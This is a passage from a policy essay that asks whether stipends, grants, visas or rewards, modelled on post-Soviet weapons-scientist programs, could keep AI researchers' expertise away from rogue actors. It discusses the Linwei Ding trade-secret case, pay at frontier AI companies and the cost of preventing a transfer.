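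Eighty of the authors had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them now work in China. The first study, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, reports that 63 percent of those with American ties had spent only one year in the country. The 80 are also the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, though a few famous researchers can raise such an average considerably. They may have learned important methods in America, but American universities and companies may also have attracted people who were already exceptional.

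The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors held a foreign degree. Johnston and Zegart, however, found that only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions. The two groups may not be the same, and a person can gain a foreign affiliation through a research visit or a job without earning a degree. DeepSeek therefore benefited from some contact with foreign institutions but did not depend on hiring researchers away from American companies. A program that persuaded every Chinese researcher in the United States to stay would not have prevented R1.

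### The know-how that employees may lawfully take

A trade secret is information that a business keeps confidential because it has commercial value. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. An engineer who has learned to recognize a failing training run may use that skill at a competitor the next week, but he may not bring his old employer's chip designs.

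Much of the tacit knowledge in AI can therefore move legally. Frequent job changes also spread ideas between institutions and countries, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that breakthroughs rarely stay in one place as a result. Wu and Yao took years of experience to Chinese companies and could be useful there without stealing any files. Their moves fall into two categories, since ByteDance and Tencent are commercial rivals of the researchers' former employers and are based in a rival great power.

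### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took files as well as know-how. He had come to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to his personal cloud account, and he continued for about a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the total that prosecutors cited as more than 500 files. An indictment from 2025 alleged more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

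Ding's files described how to build and run Google's AI supercomputers, including the chips, the equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They did not include the weights of a finished model. A company with the files still had to get or make chips, build the data center and find people who could adapt the software.

Ding first intended to benefit Rongshu, a young Chinese company that wanted him as its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still employed at Google. He told potential investors that he had experience with Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". During one of his trips to China, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it appear that Ding was at the office. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks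 before he resigned.

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that they argued the documents were not legally trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

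On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

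Prosecutors had some evidence that Ding wanted to help China. He stressed China's AI policies in presentations to investors, and he applied to a Shanghai city government talent program with a plan to help China build internationally competitive computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and the judge was asking what he had known or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. Applicants for government money also have an obvious reason to describe their businesses as serving the nation.

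Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defense official who follows such cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology. That behavior fits a founder seeking investors better than an agent working quietly for a state. As the convictions stand, Ding stole secrets for companies, including his own, and nobody has proved that he did it for the Chinese government. The Justice Department is appealing the judge's decision on the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

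On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The department accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied having invested. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do" with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

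How much China gained is uncertain. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, far less than the Google-scale supercomputer Ding had promised investors. The theft proves that one employee of a leading company could copy valuable files for a year, but not that his buyers could use them.

### Sanctioned states and armed groups

The researchers and files described so far went to companies in China. Transfers to a minor hostile regime or a terrorist group would be harder to observe, and the importance of any discovered case would depend on what the recruit could do.

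A rogue actor can find or train people to use chatbots or run downloaded models almost anywhere, but few people have helped train a frontier model. An armed group that uses AI to write propaganda may therefore not have recruited an expert in building AI.

Published research is similarly limited evidence. The Economist's ranking of countries by their number of top AI researchers includes Iran, far below the leaders, but not North Korea. Iran's place shows that some people there do work good enough for a leading conference, but not that any of them could train a frontier model or that they work for the government. North Korea's absence is equally weak evidence that it has no capable researchers, because a secretive state would be unlikely to send its best ones to present their results abroad.

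Instead of recruiting researchers, a hostile state could also get someone hired under a false identity at a company with valuable files. That person would need ordinary programming skills and the right access, and would not appear in any count of leading researchers.

Stolen secrets can also reach a buyer through a broker. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian whose company does business as Operation Zero, along with a linked firm in the United Arab Emirates, for brokering secrets stolen from an American company. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies these sanctions as the first under the law that the department later applied to Zhisuan. The case did not concern AI models, but it suggests how an employee could sell secrets without learning who would use them. The Hong Kong company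 that advertised former Soviet weapons experts in 1993 offered buyers a similar service for hiring people.

### What governments forbid researchers to do

Both the United States and China have made it harder for researchers to move. The United States restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. InfoCom reports that Beijing can now impose exit bans lasting months or years on Chinese citizens who violate export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security. This is narrower than a travel ban on everyone who works in AI, but a researcher who isn't sure which knowledge is subject to export controls might still decide not to take a foreign job.

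US sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus bar Americans from investing in the firms or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). This cuts off some of the companies' possible funding, but they keep anything Ding taught them.

Controls aimed at a few people can alienate many others. Under its China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted a series of American academics of Chinese origin, and most of the prosecutions failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to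 institutions in China.

If such treatment persuades researchers to work in China, it moves expertise to the country the controls were meant to keep it from. Researchers cite visas and suspicion among their reasons for going home. But most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed through these years, so suspicion alone was apparently not enough to make them leave. It may have had more effect on students who had not yet come.

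### Motives in the Soviet and AI cases

The main argument for paying Soviet weapons scientists was that they were poor, and AI researchers mostly are not. The Qiming Plan, one of China's programs to bring researchers home, offers more than $100,000 a year, plus research grants and help with housing. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie China study, says that AI pay in China has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. According to the other InfoCom article, top researchers earn more in China than in Silicon Valley after adjusting for taxes and living costs.

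Pay still matters to people who are not poor, but it is one consideration among several. Early-career researchers who had moved back to China told The Economist about the strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Some also complained of long hours and fierce competition. Chinese companies recruit openly for these jobs, whereas an Iranian delegation looking for a bioweapons expert in the 1990s had to be far more discreet. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that ByteDance, Ant Group and others had booths at NeurIPS.

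National loyalty helped keep Russian scientists away from foreign buyers, but a Chinese researcher in California who feels loyal to China has a reason to leave. Someone who moves for that reason would probably be unwilling to work for a terrorist group, so the rising number of returns to China doesn't suggest that rogue actors could recruit more easily.

Ideology and coercion are harder to assess because they leave little trace in employment data. An employee who leaked model weights out of conviction, as Fuchs leaked atomic secrets, or because a government had threatened his family, would still be listed as working for an ordinary company or university.

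Ding's case is the closest to the fear that Soviet weapons scientists would sell what they knew, but he was a well-employed engineer who wanted to run his own company, and his buyers were investors. One case does not show how common his motive is, and prosecutors learn only of thefts that somebody detects.

The records also miss help that a person gives without changing jobs. All of these studies would count a researcher in California who secretly advised a foreign group by video call as having stayed in the United States.

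## Whether stipends or grants could keep AI expertise from rogue actors

Few proposals for governing AI cite the science centers as a model for AI staff. Writers on the subject often draw on nuclear history, but mostly on its treaties and inspection agencies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, lists precedents for international AI institutions that include the physics laboratory CERN, the United Nations' climate panel and several arms control treaties.

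The clearest exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues expect some experts to lose their jobs as a result. Their commentary on the treaty cites the ISTC as a sign that incentives could complement penalties in keeping these experts away from banned research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposed the plan again the following May.

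The articles on research controls provide for penalties, interviews with former researchers, auditors inside high-risk organizations and monitoring of researchers' employment. An earlier version, *Article IX*, also called for monitoring researchers' whereabouts. Neither version offers unemployed researchers incentives such as a stipend or a job.

Scher and colleagues also cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring employment. This overstates what the center did, because it checked only the days of work it paid for. But they do warn in the draft that a precedent shows only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

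Scher, the lead author, moves further from redirection in a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). It lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with a research ban, and none is a stipend or a job program. The only people he suggests rewarding are whistleblowers.

### The case for a fund during an agreed slowdown

An agreement to stop frontier research would recreate some of the conditions of 1992. Thousands of experts could lose their work at once because of a political decision. Many would also lose savings, since AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 forum post, points out that these shares would probably fall in value if the companies stopped building new models. A secret project could then offer researchers both money and the work they had been forced to give up.

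Governments would know in advance when the ban would take effect, so they could open a fund for AI researchers that same day. They had no such notice of the Soviet collapse in 1991, and the Makeyev engineers and Danilenko looked for work abroad before the relevant science center had made its first grants.

The most important AI experts would be few enough to pay. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. David Luan, who headed an Amazon research laboratory, thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing budget for a frontier model. Paying all 5,000 people $200,000 a year would cost $1 billion a year, which is close to the total the United States spent on redirection through 2008 but small compared with the AI industry's budgets. Ning Mingliang (2026),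 a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and AI chips in 2026.

Researchers put out of work by a ban would also have useful work to do. The MIRI draft permits and encourages specialized AI in fields such as drug discovery and materials science. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a safety project modeled on CERN that would give leading experts computing power and access to companies' models. The project is meant to improve safety research, but it could also employ these researchers. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and spend a decade learning to make AI safe. That effort would need many of the same people.

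Safety research might also help an agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. In one worked example, they can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, or for 25.5 months if each does matching safety research that the other can verify. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions, and the model concerns governments rather than individual researchers. It supports paying for safety work during a pause, but it does not show that the work would keep anyone from joining a secret project.

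A grant program would also keep officials in contact with the researchers. A researcher who received a suspicious offer would know whom to tell, and would risk losing a position by accepting it.

This is a good argument for preparing a fund, but it depends on an agreement that does not exist. It may also overstate how many people would need help. Most AI researchers are capable programmers with many lawful jobs open to them, while a Soviet warhead designer had few. Scher guesses that legal penalties, stigma and lost investment under a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If 5,000 people had been doing that research, what remained would equal the work of 50 to 500 people. Those who carried on despite the risk of prison might do so out of conviction, in which case a stipend would not change their minds.

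### Pay at frontier companies

Without such an agreement, the main reason for paying Soviet scientists does not apply to AI experts. A mid-level Russian researcher earned about $100 a month in the mid-1990s. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the AI company Anthropic's monthly cost per employee at more than a thousand times that amount.

Pay at OpenAI is similarly high. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* takes base salaries from the forms that American employers file when they hire foreigners. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports the Wall Street Journal's estimate of employees' stock compensation. Average pay in the company's British accounts for 2025, including both salary and shares, was 58 times the median for full-time workers in Britain, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*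 (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. As an extreme case, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

| Who | Amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level Russian researcher, mid-1990s | about $1,200 | National Research Council |
| Average ISTC participant, 2001 (grant only) | about $1,315 | ISTC |
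| OpenAI research scientist, base salary | $245,000–685,000 | Dagens |
| Average OpenAI employee, shares only | about $1.5 million | NDTV Profit |
| Average OpenAI employee in Britain, salary and shares | about £2.3 million | IT之家 |
| Average Anthropic employee, cost to the company | over $1.2 million | Hale |
| One researcher, reported Meta offer | $62.5 million | Sanders and Schneier |

Pay varies widely around the average within each company, but in Britain OpenAI's researchers were its best-paid staff. The ISTC could roughly double a poor scientist's income for $110 a month. A donor would need at least $1.2 million a year to double what Anthropic spends on an average employee. The $29.9 million that the ISTC paid 22,704 people in 2001 would be enough to do the same for about 25 such employees. Meta reportedly offered one person more than the $227 million that Congress had appropriated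 for the science centers by 2001. Adjusting for inflation would shrink these gaps, but not nearly enough to make a stipend competitive.

Another $50,000 seems unlikely to stop a researcher who would sell secrets while earning $1 million a year, even if a stipend only has to tip his decision rather than match his salary. His employer already provides what the ISTC offered, including interesting work and foreign colleagues. Public grants for safety work would also have to compete with company salaries. OpenAI advertised a job leading its preparations for AI risks at $555,000 a year plus shares.

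AI researchers' high pay may not last. Ning argues that companies pay a premium for whichever skill is scarcest, and that the premium for AI researchers would shrink if the AI race ended or another skill became scarcer. Even then, their pay would be falling from a very high level, and most could find ordinary software jobs.

Nuclear scientists typically work for the state on weapons alone, while most AI experts work for private companies on both commercial and defense products, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The ISTC could start from a list of weapons institutes, and a ministry certified who worked there. A donor in AI would have to follow individuals as they changed jobs. Ning cites one count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

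### Why payments could fail even if researchers needed them

Few Soviet citizens could design a nuclear weapon, so paying the right ones might have left a buyer without help. The group working at the frontier of AI is comparably small, but a rogue actor could adapt an open-weight model without their help. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge. If a grant led one of them to turn down an offer, the buyer could ask another.

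This leaves a stipend program with very few useful targets. The experts who are scarce enough to be worth paying already earn far more than a donor could offer. Many people with ordinary AI skills would welcome a stipend, but there are too many of them to pay. Money also would not stop someone who acts out of conviction or because a government is threatening his family.

Payments could also preserve dangerous skills. *A farewell to particles* (2023) credits the first President Bush and President Clinton with much of the survival of Russia's nuclear weapons centers in the 1990s. This is one writer's opinion, but it fits GAO's finding that American money helped weapons institutes keep younger staff. The problem could be worse in AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. A grant that kept a researcher working on advanced models would keep his skills current, while three years of teaching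 school mathematics would make them much less valuable. A grant that took him out of the field would therefore be safer, but few researchers would want one.

The value of human experts may be temporary. Scher argues that a secret project needs both experts and compute until AI systems can do AI research themselves, and only compute after that. The leading companies are already trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, a program that took as long to set up as the ISTC could begin paying researchers just as rogue actors stopped needing them.

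### Whom a program might still reach

The closest match to a Soviet weapons scientist is an AI specialist in a poor or sanctioned country whose employer has stopped paying him. If he lives in Iran or North Korea, the government that would have to approve the grant is also the likely buyer of his skills. The ISTC worked only because Russia consented. Donors would also have to make exceptions to their own sanctions to pay anyone in either country.

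Russia had few published AI researchers even before the 2022 sanctions. Fortune (2022) cites a Stanford count of fewer than 50 peer-reviewed Russian AI papers in 2019, compared with more than 2,000 from the United States. This count misses engineers in business and secret military work, who could matter more to a rogue actor than professors.

Stipends or grants are more promising in poor countries with cooperative governments. The centers in Kazakhstan and Ukraine already have experience checking projects and paying scientists directly in several former Soviet states. They could add AI specialists without a new treaty, at least those who had worked on weapons or military systems. The program would be modest, and someone would first have to show that these specialists were receiving offers that worried their governments.

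People displaced by war may have lost their homes as well as their employers. Eisner's *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists* described former Soviet military researchers who had come to the United States as refugees or immigrants and were willing to take entry-level jobs. None favored the spread of nuclear weapons, but each could have contributed to a weapons program in a country such as Iraq. Eisner argued that employing them would help keep them out of such programs at modest cost.

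Unlike the Soviet weapons scientists, a displaced AI engineer can often work for a lawful employer from wherever he is, so a residence permit and a bank account might help him more than a research grant. If he did need a grant, its length would matter as well as its size. In his National Academies study, Schweitzer warned that countries with weapons ambitions might offer high pay, and that American offers therefore had to guarantee a reliable income for several years, which a three-month emergency payment would not do.

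Layoffs and budget cuts are a weaker reason for a program. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reports that cuts to American research budgets and hiring freezes at universities have led many scientists, especially younger ones, to look for work abroad. These scientists come from all fields, and they are not necessarily looking in rogue states. Sanders and Schneier worry that companies pay AI experts so much that universities can't keep them. An AI researcher who loses a university post therefore has better prospects than most scientists.

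People whom companies dismiss as security risks are an exception, because they may be unable to find a reputable employer. Officials would also find it hardest to justify paying them, because the payments would appear to reward misconduct.

### What it would cost to prevent one transfer

How much a program would have to spend to prevent one transfer of expertise depends on four quantities. Let C be the cost per person per year, and q the share of recipients who pose a risk. Let p be the chance that such a person would transfer expertise in a given year if nobody paid him, and r the fraction of those transfers that the payment prevents. Then:

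cost per transfer prevented = C ÷ (q × p × r)

Suppose a program pays 1,000 people $50,000 each, for a total of $50 million a year. Suppose also that 100 of them pose a risk, and that without the payments each of those 100 would have a 1 percent chance of transferring expertise in a given year. That works out to one expected transfer a year. If the payments prevent half of such transfers, the program prevents one every two years on average, at a cost of $100 million.

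Nobody has measured q, p or r for AI researchers, and all the values in the table are illustrative except the average ISTC grant. An r of 50 percent is generous. Ball and Gerber's survey would imply roughly that figure if the grants had caused the whole difference between 25 and 12 percent and actual sales fell in proportion to what scientists said they would consider.

| Situation | C | q | p | r | Cost per transfer prevented |
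|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $50,000 | 10% | 1% | 50% | $100 million |
| Good targeting | $50,000 | 50% | 1% | 50% | $20 million |
| Poor targeting | $50,000 | 1% | 1% | 50% | $1 billion |
| Buyers usually find someone else | $50,000 | 10% | 1% | 10% | $500 million |
| Payment equals Anthropic's cost per employee | $1.2 million | 10% | 1% | 50% | $2.4 billion |
| Payment equals the average ISTC grant in 2001 | $1,315 | 10% | 1% | 50% | $2.6 million |

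If the other values stay the same, preventing each transfer costs about 900 times as much with payments that match Anthropic's costs as with payments the size of the average ISTC grant. This is the best argument for the original programs, which could waste most of their money on harmless people and still be worth the cost. A program for AI experts could afford much less waste. IPP's record is discouraging, since more than half of the people on the projects GAO analyzed had claimed no weapons experience.

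A program breaks even when the cost of preventing one transfer equals the harm the average transfer would do. If that harm is $1 billion, the starting example is worth ten times its cost, and the poorly targeted program breaks even. But most transfers might do no harm, because the buyer lacks chips or a team. If only one in 50 causes $1 billion of damage and the rest cause none, the average harm is $20 million, and only the well-targeted program and the one with ISTC-sized grants are worthwhile.

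Better screening can lower the cost considerably. Suppose that one candidate in 100 poses a risk and that vetting costs $5,000 per person. Finding each risky person would then cost $500,000, plus $50,000 for his stipend:

cost per transfer prevented = $550,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $110 million

That is about a ninth of the cost of paying all 100 people without screening. The example counts only the first year's payments and assumes perfect vetting, which no agency can achieve. If officials could identify the risky people this well, they might prefer to deny them access to sensitive files, which would cost less than a stipend. Paying people because they look dangerous would also give others a reason to look dangerous, much as the directors of Soviet institutes gained by warning that their staff were desperate.

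A voluntary program that paid researchers to leave frontier AI work would probably first attract those who already worried about that work, and they are among the least likely to help a terrorist group. Their departure would leave the company with a less cautious staff, and the people most open to an offer from a rogue actor would still be there.

### What AI safety grants can tell us

Some programs already move people into work on AI safety, but they select for talent and commitment rather than for the risk that someone will sell their skills to rogue actors. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, announces fellowships for work on public policy. The number of applicants shows that many people want such work, but it doesn't show that any of them would otherwise have sold their skills.

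A fellowship that recruits people from outside AI adds new experts instead of redirecting existing ones. That may be good for safety research, but it doesn't keep expertise from rogue actors, and it could slightly increase the number of people they might approach.

Larger payments have mostly been proposals in forum posts. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* suggests offering leading mathematicians and programmers about $5 million for a year's work on making advanced AI safe. Most would come from outside frontier AI, so this would also be recruitment. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* is closer to redirection, because it suggests paying people who now make AI more capable perhaps $1 million each to study the safety problem. Its author acknowledges that the plan could backfire by intensifying the AI race.

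A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* expected that 1,000 paid researchers would find reasons to believe they had solved the problem without understanding why it was hard. A donor would therefore need a way to judge their work. The science centers could send a specialist to check whether a team had built a water pump or a detector. Safety research is harder to check because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable.

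FAS or a similar organization could learn more by comparing its fellows with applicants it had narrowly rejected and finding out, several years later, how many in each group worked on safety, at frontier companies or elsewhere. Like Ganguli's study of Soros's grants, this would show whether the money changes careers. But it could not show whether a fellowship prevents transfers to rogue actors, since there might be no such transfers even among thousands of applicants.

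### Visas, rewards, prosecution and security

Unlike a stipend, a visa lets an expert earn a market salary. Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act in 1992 to help weapons experts settle in the United States. Immigration doesn't require a foreign ministry to approve a project, although a government can still stop people from leaving. It also reduces the number of experts within easy reach of a hostile regime. Its main disadvantage is that an immigrant may join a frontier AI company and gain access to more valuable secrets than he had before, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

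In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work there. Dagens reports that OpenAI still hired more than 60 people from overseas in the last quarter of that year. A rich company can pay the fee for a researcher it wants, but a displaced engineer with ordinary skills is less likely to find an employer who will pay it.

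Governments can also pay whistleblowers, but only when they provide information. The American securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar system for secret AI projects, along with asylum for informants and their families. A $10 million reward that exposed one transfer would cost $10 million plus the expense of checking false reports, however many harmless researchers there were. A stipend program in the starting example would spend ten times as much per transfer prevented. The comparison is imperfect because a reward may expose a transfer only after it has happened, and it works only if someone else knows about the transfer.

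Prosecutors can charge people whatever they earn, if investigators can catch them, but Ding's short sentence may not deter many others. Prosecution is even less effective against someone who advises a foreign group from a country that will not extradite him. Scher also proposes sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. These could identify people willing to sell their expertise, which surveys and grant records never did, but they could also entrap people who would never have met a real buyer.

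Vetting and physical security protect the things an expert would need, so they do not depend on changing his mind. Chip controls are limited, however, because a hired researcher could develop new methods on equipment that inspectors would probably never find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight advanced chips to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. To test his ideas at full scale and train a powerful model with them, the researcher would need far more chips, which are easier to detect.

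Model weights are a better target for security than expertise, because a buyer who has the weights can skip the training. If a company lets only a few employees copy its weights and records every attempt, it protects them from theft whether an engineer acts out of poverty, ambition or fear for their family, and it does not have to know in advance who might steal them.
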